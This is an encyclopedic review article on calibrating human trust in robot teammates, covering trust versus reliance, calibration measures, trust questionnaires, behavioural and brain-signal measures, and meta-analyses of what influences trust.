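# Trust Between People and Robot Teammates: How It Is Calibrated, and What Rapport-Building Communication Adds

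## What does it mean to trust a robot teammate the right amount?

Human-robot teaming is a branch of robotics and psychology that studies people and robots working together. A hybrid team has at least one person and one robot that share a goal and depend on each other's work, such as a firefighter searching a building with two wheeled rovers. The person hands part of the job to the robot, often with no chance to check the result in time, and so has to decide how much to trust it. Researchers took up the same question decades ago for autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers, and most of the vocabulary comes from that older work on automation.

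Unlike pieces of equipment, teammates are interdependent, meaning that how well one does its part changes what the others can do. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) score each team member twice for every function in a mission, once as its performer and once as a supporter of whoever performs it. The performer's scale runs from doing the function alone, through doing it with less than full reliability, down to not doing it at all. The supporter's scale separates help that would make the work more efficient, help that would make it more reliable, and help without which the function fails. A robot that misses some casualties and a person whose second look would catch some of those misses are interdependent in this sense. They do better together, provided the person knows when to take the second look.

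### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a partner when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how much the robot actually deserves that trust for a given task and situation. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the robot's advice or leaving it unsupervised.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes mostly from Lee and See's (2004) review of automation research, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, so trust comes before willingness to rely on the agent. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time to switch it on,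 or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. A person who ignores a robot's advice may therefore still trust it, and a person who leaves it alone for an hour may simply be busy.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance. An early experiment they describe shows why the confusion matters. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped users calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

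Rapport is the sense of getting along and being in step with a partner. Non-technical communication skills support working together but are not technical task skills. They include greeting, encouraging, checking understanding and admitting error. People might well trust a friendlier robot more, but this is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

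Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, distinguish misuse of automation, which is relying on it where its assumptions do not hold, from disuse, which is rejecting capabilities it has. They give two accidents as examples of misuse. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

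Misuse and disuse describe behaviour. The matching terms for trust are overtrust, which is more trust than the robot's trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust, which is less. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but only through the chain just described, which can be interrupted.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capability. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below. The graph requires trust and capability to share a scale, which is fairly easy when the robot's answers are either right or wrong and the person can say how often they expect it to be right. It is harder when trust is measured by questionnaire, because a score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of performance.

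Lee and See add two properties that trust needs besides being near the diagonal on average. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person might trust a robot's map of a building but doubt its reports of casualties. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as conditions change instead of following a long-run average.

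People find specificity, or matching their trust to each robot's own reliability, hard. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four drones whose software identified targets, and could open each image to check it. For some participants, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right; for the rest, all four were always right. People who received accuracy information trusted the faulty drone much less than the other three. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people whose four drones were all perfect. The researchers call this the system-wide trust effect. Participants without accuracy information did not distinguish between the drones in their trust ratings.

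A generally trusting disposition is different from overtrust. Lee and See report a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust both up and down, but say this needs more research.

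### A search robot in smoke

A hypothetical example shows why a robot's average accuracy can mislead. A robot searches rooms and reports whether each one holds a casualty. Its reports are right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in smoke, and the two conditions are equally common. Its human teammate, working alone, is right 75% of the time in both conditions. For each room, the person chooses between the robot's answer and their own.

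| When the person relies on the robot | Right in clear air | Right in smoke | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Only in smoke | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Always relying on the robot and never relying on it produce the same result. The team does better than either the person or the robot would alone only if the person relies on the robot in clear air and stops relying on it when smoke comes in.

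Suppose a person reports 75% trust in the robot everywhere. This matches the robot's average accuracy, so the person is perfectly calibrated on average. That doesn't help them, because their trust is 15 points too low in clear air and 15 points too high in smoke, which makes it wrong in every room. Since they trust the robot equally in both conditions, they have no reason to treat clear air and smoke differently.

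Another person might report 80% trust in clear air and 40% in smoke. This person undertrusts the robot in both conditions, by 15 points on average, and looks worse on a simple calibration score. But 80% is above the 75% they achieve alone and 40% is below it, so they correctly rely on the robot in clear air and on themselves in smoke, and the team reaches 82.5%. For a choice like this, the person only needs to judge correctly whether the robot is better or worse than the alternative.

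People also have to judge their own skill, since that is the alternative to relying on the robot. Even if they rated the robot accurately, someone who believed they were right 95% of the time would never rely on it, and someone who put their own accuracy at 50% always would. In both cases they would be right 75% of the time.

The same numbers can be used to compare two effects that a robot's talk might have. If friendly conversation adds ten points to the trust of the person who began at 75% everywhere, they now trust the robot at 85% in both conditions, but they still always rely on it and are still right 75% of the time. If the robot instead warns that its camera works poorly in smoke, the person's trust might fall to 60% in smoke and rise to 90% in clear air. Their average trust is still 75%, but the team now gets 82.5% of the rooms right. Researchers who measured only average trust would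 conclude that the conversation succeeded and the warning had no effect.

### Enough trust for the task

In real tasks, some errors matter more than others, which the smoke example ignores. A robot that is right 90% of the time may be reliable enough to draw a floor plan but far too unreliable to declare a building empty of people. Webb and Hunt (2026) start from this point in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. They argue that the trust a team needs changes with the task and the situation, even while a person's trust in the robot stays constant. They aim for trust satisficing, which means keeping trust at a level good enough for what the team has to do next.

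In Webb and Hunt's framework, the team (or software on its behalf) keeps estimating trust during a mission and compares it with what the coming task requires. If the two don't match, the team can raise trust by building or repairing it, lower trust ("dampening") when the robot's abilities are becoming a poor match for the task, or lower the requirement by giving the person more control, up to steering the robot by hand. A slow rover mapping an empty building may run on its own, but a person should take back control of an unreliable drone flying near civilians. Webb and Hunt also think that some morally sensitive decisions require more trust than a robot can earn, and that a person must then supervise closely or do the task.

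An earlier paper from the same project, *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023), is more explicit about a threshold, saying that trust estimates must reach a certain level before a mission can proceed effectively. Its working hypothesis is that the weakest member limits trust in the whole system, although a task that involves only some members needs sufficient trust only among them.

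Sufficiency and calibration often lead to the same recommendation, but they conflict when the robot is less capable than the task demands. If the team in the smoke example requires 70% trust before it lets the robot clear a room alone, the person's 60% trust falls short, even though it is correct. Raising it to 70% would meet the requirement and let the mission go on, but the person would then overtrust a robot that gets four rooms in ten wrong. Having the person check each room would lower the requirement and leave their trust accurate. Webb and Hunt clearly intend the second course in a case like this, since they include dampening for robots that do not suit the task. But a system that tracked only the person's trust and the required level could not distinguish the two courses. It would also need an independent estimate of how well the robot sees in smoke.

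Baber and colleagues describe a conflict in the other direction, where the teammate most suitable for a function may be the one the others trust least. It may then be better to give the job to the next most suitable teammate. For example, suppose one rover is right 90% of the time but the team trusts it at only 50% after one bad morning, while a second rover is right 80% of the time and trusted at 80%. If the task requires 70% trust, the team sends the second rover. In an emergency that is probably sensible, since nobody has time to change the team's mind. But the rover they send is ten percentage points less accurate, and the team still underestimates the better one. Lee and See explain that people do not use what they do not trust, so they get little evidence that could increase their trust.

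The same weakness affects any scheme that sets a robot's independence by a person's trust. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023), which deals with search and rescue, recommends matching the robot's level of autonomy to the person's level of trust so that its behaviour does not surprise them. If the person overtrusts the robot, that rule gives it too much freedom. Sufficiency is safe only where trust is already roughly accurate. It adds to the older account the option of changing the job. De Visser and colleagues' diagram of calibration has one arrow for repairing trust and another for dampening it, but neither represents a change in what the job requires.

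### Ability and integrity

So far, trust has meant trust in what the robot can do, but between people it usually means more. Lee and See adopt a widely used framework by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which bases trust on ability, integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (meaning well towards that person). For example, a colleague can have great ability but lack the integrity to avoid cutting corners when nobody is looking.

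Ordinary speakers make a similar distinction. In a study that Malle and Ullman (2023) summarise in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into anywhere from two to six groups. The words fell along a performance axis, with groups for reliable and competent, and a moral axis, with groups for ethical, transparent and benevolent. When people rate actual robots and can mark words as not fitting, they do so more often for simple robots, especially with the moral words.

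Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that the moral side of trust matters for machines in war and medicine. He compares a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians with one that strikes less reliably because its designers built in safeguards. He thinks it is a mistake to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a purely offensive drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting another army might trust it highly.

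One could reply that restraint is just another ability. A system that detects civilians and holds fire can do something the other system cannot, and an engineer could measure this just like a hit rate. The dispute is over whether restraint involves anything beyond that measurable ability.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that machines lack much of what trust requires. On his analysis, trusting someone means being confident in them, believing them competent and being vulnerable to what they do. It also means being open to betrayal and expecting them to act from goodwill or from a commitment to what they ought to do. AI systems can satisfy the first three conditions but fail the rest, because they have no goodwill and nobody can hold them responsible. Ryan calls what remains reliance, by which he means depending on something without regard to its motives (a different sense from reliance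 as observed behaviour). He worries that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it. He also considers the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's softer view that machines can earn "quasi trust" because they appear to us as something like social partners, but answers that this is misplaced trust.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) bases a related argument on our reactions. We feel wronged when a person deceives us, but only frustrated when a car breaks down. The paper discusses an opposing view from Simion and Kelp, who hold that a thing is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that artefacts have obligations because their functions come with norms. The paper questions whether a tool can have commitments in that sense, but allows that honesty applies to AI systems that people treat as appropriate to trust. The argument therefore does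 not rule out every machine, and whether it applies to a given robot depends on whether that robot is more like a tool or an agent.

People's reactions do not settle the philosophical question, but they show that it comes up in practice. Webb and Hunt quote a participant whose robots had stopped responding because the experimenters had interrupted communications: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." That sounds much more like betrayal than annoyance at a faulty radio. People still see robots as morally weaker partners, though. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants gave a human adviser an average moral-trust rating of 4.55 and a robot adviser 3.66. But robots could score higher on trust in capacity, averaging 5.15 to humans' 4.66 among advisers who recommended taking action. In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust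 Violation by a Robot* (2021), Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues proposed to test the difference directly in a search-and-rescue task by comparing a robot's performance failure with a moral failure of equal size.

A middle position suits teams better than either extreme. Hunt and colleagues attach integrity to a robot's actions, so nobody has to attribute a mind to the robot. An action shows integrity if, in its context, it supports the team and keeps to principles such as the law. A robot can collect a reward for itself without doing wrong if no one else is affected, but not if it could have helped a trapped teammate instead. Its reputation is the record of such actions. Hunt and colleagues leave the choice of values to people because they doubt that anyone can write social values down clearly enough for a machine to apply them. Lee and See say that automation has no intentions of its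 own but embodies those of its designers.

Calibrated trust means something different under each of these positions. If Ryan is right, any trust in a robot's goodwill is overtrust, however well the robot behaves. If Hunt and colleagues are right, a person's trust in a robot's integrity can be judged against its record, much as trust in its ability to see through smoke can. And if the intentions are the designers', a robot's friendly manner is poor evidence of them, and a person who wants to know whether the robot will put the team first should find out what its makers built it to do.

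## How do researchers measure trust in a robot?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers must infer it from something they can record. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes three kinds of measure. In self-report, people answer questions about the robot. Behavioural measures record choices, such as whether a person delegates a task to it. Psychophysiological measures track signals such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. The three can give different results for the same people and robot.

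### Questionnaires

Most researchers use questionnaires, but they don't all use the same ones. A systematic review, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), found that 26.5% of studies in human-robot interaction (HRI) used custom questions, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Another 20.6% used validated scales, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure.

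Five published scales measure trust in different things. The oldest is a checklist for automation, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Most people cite the 2000 journal version. Schaefer wrote the Trust Perception Scale-HRI for robots, and Malle and Ullman wrote their multidimensional measure for any agent. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2016) developed a scale for factory robots. Yagoda and Gillan's *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* (2012) covers the whole team.

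| Scale | Items | Answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' checklist | 12 | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | "I am wary of the system" |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40, or 14 in the short form | 0% to 100% | "What % of the time will this robot act consistently?" |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 20, or 10 in the short form | A rating, or "Does Not Fit" | "Sincere" |
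| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration | 10 | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy" |
| HRI Trust Scale | 36 | Strongly disagree to strongly agree | "Team backup is reliable" |

Jian and colleagues started their checklist with 96 words connected with trust or distrust, which seven graduate students in linguistics and English helped them choose. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Words rated high for one tended strongly to be rated low for the other, with a correlation of about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Thirty more people, ten of them thinking specifically about machines, then compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers grouped the words that people found similar and wrote one item for each group. Some groups were odd. For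 example, the item "The system is reliable" stands for a group that also contained "friendship" and "love."

Nobody in these studies used a machine, and Jian and colleagues left validating the scale to later experiments. Even so, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered and that it skews answers towards positive ratings. This skew matters little when researchers compare two groups who fill in the same form, but it could make people appear to overtrust a robot when they don't. The scale also includes the item "I am familiar with the system". If researchers reverse the five negative items and average all 12, a person who spends a week with a bad robot gains points just for becoming familiar with it.

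Schaefer's total score averages very different things, which limits its use for measuring calibration even though it is a percentage, like a robot's success rate. Suppose a person using the 14-item form gives a silent robot 0% on the three items about feedback, information and communicating with people, and the best possible answer on the other 11. The average is 79%, even though this person expects the robot to do its job perfectly. The 40-item form also includes "friendly", "pleasant" and "openly communicate". A chattier robot could score higher on these without anyone expecting it to work better, so the long form is a poor way to test whether friendly talk raises trust in a robot's ability.

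Documentation also varies. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue, grades how thoroughly researchers developed and reported each scale. Its entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) gives Schaefer's scale 31%, partly because the 2016 paper reports no figure for internal consistency, meaning how well a person's answers to different items go together. The database gives the industrial scale 85%, Yagoda and Gillan's 77% and the first version of Malle and Ullman's 62%. A low grade gives readers less reason to assume that a scale works, but it does not show that the scale fails.

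Malle and Ullman's measure has good internal consistency, but its five parts overlap. Scores on the parts often correlate above 0.5, and when the researchers group items that people answer alike, they usually find two groups (performance and moral) rather than five. They have some evidence that the finer division is useful. In Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the other scores. This matters for studies of rapport because an encouraging robot might seem more benevolent but no more reliable, and an average over all 20 items would hide the difference. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) cautions that the measure may not work reliably in real interactions, because people in the validation studies read sentences about a robot.

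Charalambous and colleagues did use real robots. They first collected people's opinions to find themes for their scale's items, then tested the items in three trials with different types of industrial robot. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts their scale, which captures how the interaction felt, with Schaefer's, which mainly captures a considered judgement of performance. The two can differ, since someone may know that a robot arm is reliable and still feel uneasy when it moves close to them.

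Yagoda and Gillan's scale includes items on the supervisor, the team's planning, the physical environment and the signal, so a low score could come from a bad radio link or a careless colleague. The score is useful for measuring whether people trust the whole operation, but it is hard to compare with what the robot can do.

### Questions that do not fit the robot

People usually answer every item on a questionnaire, even items that make little sense to them. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let participants reject such items in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* In the first of two online studies, 78 people read about a guide robot that wandered into the wrong room on the way to a meeting and later, during a fire alarm, beckoned them away from the exit sign. Each person filled in one questionnaire and could mark any item as not applicable, either to this robot or to robots in general.

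People marked an average of 34% of the items in the sincere and ethical half of Malle and Ullman's measure as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 7% in the capable and reliable half and none in Schaefer's short form. But they marked 15% of the items in Schaefer's form as not applicable to this particular robot. About a third of people, for example, thought that "communicates with people" did not apply to the robot, which couldn't talk.

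The reasons people gave for their ratings are more worrying than the percentages. One participant could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, and people who reasoned this way often strongly agreed that the robot was genuine, which raised the trust score. Others thought that such words described only humans and gave neutral or low ratings, which lowered it. Yet both groups had much the same view of the machine, that it can't be insincere.

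The second study, with 126 people, suggests that the awkward items are worth keeping, because words that seem absurd for one robot can be useful for another. Some participants read the same fire story, and others read about a humanoid robot that promised not to immobilise them in a video game, did it anyway and apologised. For the "sincere" and "ethical" items, the share marked as not applicable to robots in general was 19% after the fire story and 4% after the game story.

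Chita-Tegmark and colleagues also compared people who could skip items with people who had to answer everything, and found no significant difference in overall trust scores. But the more often people skipped an item, the more often those who had to answer it chose "neither disagree nor agree", or 0% on Schaefer's form. A mid-scale score may therefore reflect either moderate trust or confusion about the question. The researchers recommend offering "not applicable" and "not enough information" as answers, and reporting how many people choose them.

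### Why rapport needs its own scale

*Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (Lin, Dinner and colleagues, 2025) measures rapport with 18 items, each a word or short phrase. People rate how present each one was in the interaction, using a five-point scale. Twelve items, including warmth, respect and getting along, form a factor called Connection. The other six, including attentiveness, smooth flow and equal participation, form a factor called Coordination. The rapport score is the average of the two factor averages, so each Coordination item counts twice as much as each Connection item.

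The researchers began with 27 candidate items and asked 288 people to rate one of four videos of a person with a robot. They kept an item only if it had a loading of at least 0.6 on one factor and no more than 0.3 on the other. They dropped "trust" because it was moderately related to both factors (loadings of 0.56 and 0.37). Next, 201 people rated four new videos. Scores on the new scale agreed closely with those from an older rapport scale for virtual characters (a correlation of 0.84) and matched people's own rankings of the videos slightly better than the older scale did.

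In one study, 44 museum visitors told a small robot about a personal problem. For half of them, the robot nodded and gave a sympathetic reply that fitted the problem. For the other half, it only told them to go on. Average rapport was 3.44 with the responsive robot and 2.37 with the other. Visitors also rated the responsive robot as more competent, 4.03 against 2.32. But this was a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person controlled the robot, so the fitting replies were evidence of the operator's understanding, not the robot's. We can't judge whether the higher competence rating was more or less accurate without knowing what the robot could do alone.

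The loadings show that rapport and trust are related, so the case for measuring them separately depends on examples of one without the other. Khan (2026) gives several in *What Are We Measuring?*, though they concern bonding, a longer-lasting attachment than the rapport of a single meeting. People trust a robot vacuum cleaner without feeling close to it. Care-home residents become upset when staff take away PARO, a companion robot that performs no task they could rely on it for. In another study, 18 of 19 families still had a reading robot four years after it arrived, although their children had outgrown it. A trust questionnaire would miss these attachments, and a rapport questionnaire would not show whether people trust the vacuum cleaner to work.

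Khan goes further and treats bonding and trust as independent dimensions. There is little evidence that they are fully independent, and Khan knows of no long-term study that has measured both bodily signs of bonding and trust on a validated scale. But if the two can differ at all, researchers who want to know whether rapport affects trust have to measure both.

### What people do with the robot

Measuring behaviour avoids the problem of puzzling words. Researchers can count how often people follow a robot's advice, hand it a task, check its work or step in to correct it. In the four-drone experiment described earlier, for example, opening an image to check it was a sign of lower trust. But these counts measure reliance, and people can rely on a robot for reasons other than trust.

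The best-known mismatch between ratings and behavior comes from Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Participants met a home robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. It then made unusual requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a plant pot. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but most of them still did what it asked. Perhaps they were being polite or curious, or they assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let anything bad happen, in which case compliance in a laboratory may partly measure trust in the people who run it. Similar doubts apply to the simulated emergency that Khan mentions, in which all 26 participants followed a robot although half had just seen it perform badly.

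Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, found a similar gap with a software agent. Nineteen pairs of students placed crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver, and the agent added 12 pins of its own in each round. The researchers measured reliance by counting how many of those pins a person left in place. When the agent was less reliable, reported trust fell clearly, but reliance fell by only about a third of a pin out of 12, which was not statistically significant. The true drop was probably less than one pin. People did take about 14 seconds longer to move the pins they rejected, an effect of the agent's reliability that researchers would have missed if they had only counted pins.

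The choice of measure may affect which partner people appear to trust more. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people relied on a robot partner 28% of the time and on a human one 22% of the time. They gave the human a higher trust rating during the task (3.66 against 3.30), but the robot scored higher on Malle and Ullman's measure afterwards (3.87 against 3.31). Each group had only 33 or 34 people and their answers varied a lot, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

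### Scoring influence

Influence is a more graded measure of how much a person follows a robot's advice. The person ranks ten items, for instance by how useful they would be after a crash in the desert. The robot then gives its own ranking, the two discuss it, and the person ranks the items again. Influence is how far the second ranking has moved towards the robot's.

To measure the distance between two rankings, researchers can use the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Ten items make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), so the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 45 for exact opposites. The score is then:

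influence = (distance from the robot before talking) − (distance from the robot after talking)

In the example below, letters stand for the ten items, and an expert's ranking serves as the right answer.

| Ranking | Order | Distance from robot | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | A B C D E F G H I J | 0 | 4 |
| Person, before | E A B C D J F G H I | 8 | 4 |
| Person, after | A B E C D F G J H I | 4 | 4 |
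| Expert | E A B C D F G H I J | 4 | 0 |

Before the conversation, the person ranks E above four items that the robot ranks above E, and J above four items that the robot ranks above J. They therefore order eight pairs differently, which is a distance of 8. Afterwards they order only four pairs differently, so influence is 8 − 4 = 4. A negative score would mean that the person's ranking had moved away from the robot's.

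The person's starting point limits the score. This person started at a distance of 8 and could have moved by at most 8, while someone who started at a distance of 2 could have moved by only 2, however much they trusted the robot. Dividing the score by the starting distance helps, and gives 50% here. People may also change their minds just because they are doing the task a second time, so a careful experiment needs a comparison group that ranks the items twice without the robot's advice.

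The influence score doesn't measure whether the person was right to move. In this example, the robot was right about J and wrong about E. The person moved halfway towards the robot's ranking on both and ended up exactly as far from the expert's ranking as before. A robot that was right about everything could have produced the same influence score of 4 and a much better ranking.

### Bodies and brains

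Physiological signals can be recorded continuously, whereas questionnaires interrupt the task or come after it, and behaviour gives information only when the person has a choice to make. Researchers have tried heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and two ways of recording brain activity from outside the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp and tracks rapid changes in it. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the head to track blood oxygen. It is slower than EEG but locates brain activity more precisely.

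Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, recorded EEG from ten students. Each student supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured blocks on a rack, supposedly aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30% without warning. To report their trust, students could move a slider between no trust and complete trust at any time, and they did so between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

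The researchers then fitted regression models, which estimated trust as a number from the brain signals rather than sorting moments into categories such as "trusting" and "distrusting". One kind of model used the strength of the signal in each brain region, and the other used how closely activity in different parts of the brain was synchronised. The second kind generally made smaller errors, but the reduction ranged from a few per cent for some participants to more than half for one. These figures compare the two kinds of model and do not show how often either was correct.

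Each model learned to predict where one person would put the slider, so it can't correct for careless use of the slider. Bales and colleagues found that the models did worst for people who moved theirs often and by large amounts. They also tested each model on randomly chosen moments from the same session it was trained on, so it is unclear how well it would work the next day, let alone on another person. The models also don't measure whether trust is warranted. If a person trusted the arm completely while it was misplacing most of the blocks, a perfect model would report complete trust.

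In their fNIRS work, Eloy and colleagues instead compared the 15 seconds before a person moved one of the agent's pins, which they treated as distrust, with similar periods when the person left the pin alone, which they treated as trust. In some conditions, part of the front of the brain that people use to reason about others was more active before a person moved a pin. But a person might move a pin because they have a better idea for it, without distrusting the agent in general. The comparison also covered several brain regions and conditions, so a few differences could have appeared by chance. Eloy and colleagues describe earlier work by Hirshfield and others that did train a classifier. It detected suspicion with 76% accuracy in people whose data had not been used to train it, but they were suspicious of a human partner.

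Gaze falls somewhere between a behavioural and a physiological measure of trust. A person who keeps glancing at a robot may be checking up on it because they distrust it. But people also look at a robot when it chats and gestures, so researchers studying rapport could easily mistake interest for distrust.

### Calibration needs a second number

All of these methods describe the person. To measure calibration, researchers also have to measure the robot, and on the same scale. One simple way is to ask people how often they expect the robot to succeed at each of several tasks, and compare the answers with how often it does:

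calibration error = (|t₁ − r₁| + |t₂ − r₂| + … + |tₙ − rₙ|) ÷ n

Here t is the success rate the person expects on a task, r is the robot's real success rate, and n is the number of tasks. The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so overtrust on one task can't cancel undertrust on another. Without the bars, the result is positive if the person overtrusts the robot on average and negative if they undertrust it.

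Suppose researchers test how a friendly conversation affects people's trust in two robots, one that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. People expect either robot to be right 70% of the time before the conversation and 80% of the time afterwards.

| Robot's real success rate | Trust before | Trust after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 10 points |
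| 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 20 points |

The conversation raises trust by ten points with both robots. This cuts the calibration error from 20 points to 10 with the better robot and raises it from 10 to 20 with the worse one. A study that tested only one robot would therefore find that conversation either improves or worsens calibration, depending on the robot, while the average error across both stays at 15 points. An experiment on communication therefore needs robots, or tasks, that differ in reliability.

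Most of the scales above are unsuitable for measuring t, because their total scores combine expected performance with other things. Malle and Ullman themselves accept that one question may be enough when it names the task, as in "Do you trust X to do Y?" To study calibration, researchers could ask, "How many of the next ten rooms will the robot search correctly?"

Finding r is difficult because the success rate a participant sees can differ from the robot's true rate. If a robot is right 80% of the time, a participant who watches ten attempts will see exactly eight successes only about 30% of the time, and about one participant in eight will see six or fewer. Someone who sees six successes and answers 60% will appear to undertrust the robot by 20 points, even though their estimate is sensible given what they saw. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing every participant the same fixed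 number of failures, or by comparing trust with both the true rate and the observed one.

Researchers can also use behaviour to measure calibration if they know which pieces of advice were right. Someone who accepts 90% of a robot's advice, whether it is good or bad, relies on the robot heavily but isn't telling good advice from bad. A person who accepts 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad relies on the robot less but uses its advice far better.

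Researchers have no agreed value of r for the moral side of trust. Malle and Ullman note that human-robot interaction largely lacks standard, well-understood criteria for validating new measures, and such criteria are hard to develop for benevolence. Researchers could count actions that helped or harmed a teammate, much like the record of actions that Hunt and colleagues propose, but they would first have to agree on which actions count. Until then, they can show that a friendly robot seems kinder, but not whether people are right to think so.

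## How does trust change as people work with a robot?

People usually have some trust in a robot before they work with it, based on its appearance, its reputation or their experience of other machines. Each success or failure they see then raises or lowers that trust. Whether their trust ends up calibrated depends on how much each event changes it and on which events they see.

### What moves trust most

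*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) pooled 36 effects from 21 studies published between January 2011 and June 2020. Each effect is the difference in trust between two conditions, such as two versions of a robot, expressed in standard deviations so that results from different questionnaires can be averaged. After removing four extreme results, the researchers found an average effect of 0.33, between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). A new study would probably find an effect between −0.12 and 0.78, so some changes to a robot may have no effect on trust or even lower it slightly.

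McKenna and colleagues also sorted the studies by what made people vulnerable. The average effect was 0.49 when people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was. It was about 0.26 when the robot asked for personal information or when money was at stake, and 0.13 when people were close to a large, heavy robot. These data hardly support McKenna and colleagues' conclusion that researchers should concentrate on improving robots' performance. The four categories did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), and the studies in the first category mostly varied something other than performance. One compared a robot with a tablet computer, and another compared a robot that made vulnerable comments with one that made neutral comments. The study that came closest to varying performance compared algorithms with and without learning, and its result was among the four that the researchers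 removed.

An older meta-analysis provides better evidence about performance, because it sorted effects by what the researchers had varied. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found 29 studies and could use 69 correlations from ten of the papers and 47 experimental effects from eleven. They grouped influences on trust by whether they related to the robot, the person or the environment. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 update by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, keeps these categories. The 2021 figures below come from Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, which attributes them to the update.

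| Influence on trust | 2011 correlation | 2011 experiments, in standard deviations | 2021 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.27 for ability, 0.22 for other characteristics |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.27 for the team, 0.17 for the task |

The 2021 column warrants some caution because Kalluri gives the number of studies as 69 in one passage and 142 in another. The second figure is the sum of the counts for the six subcategories, so it may count some studies more than once.

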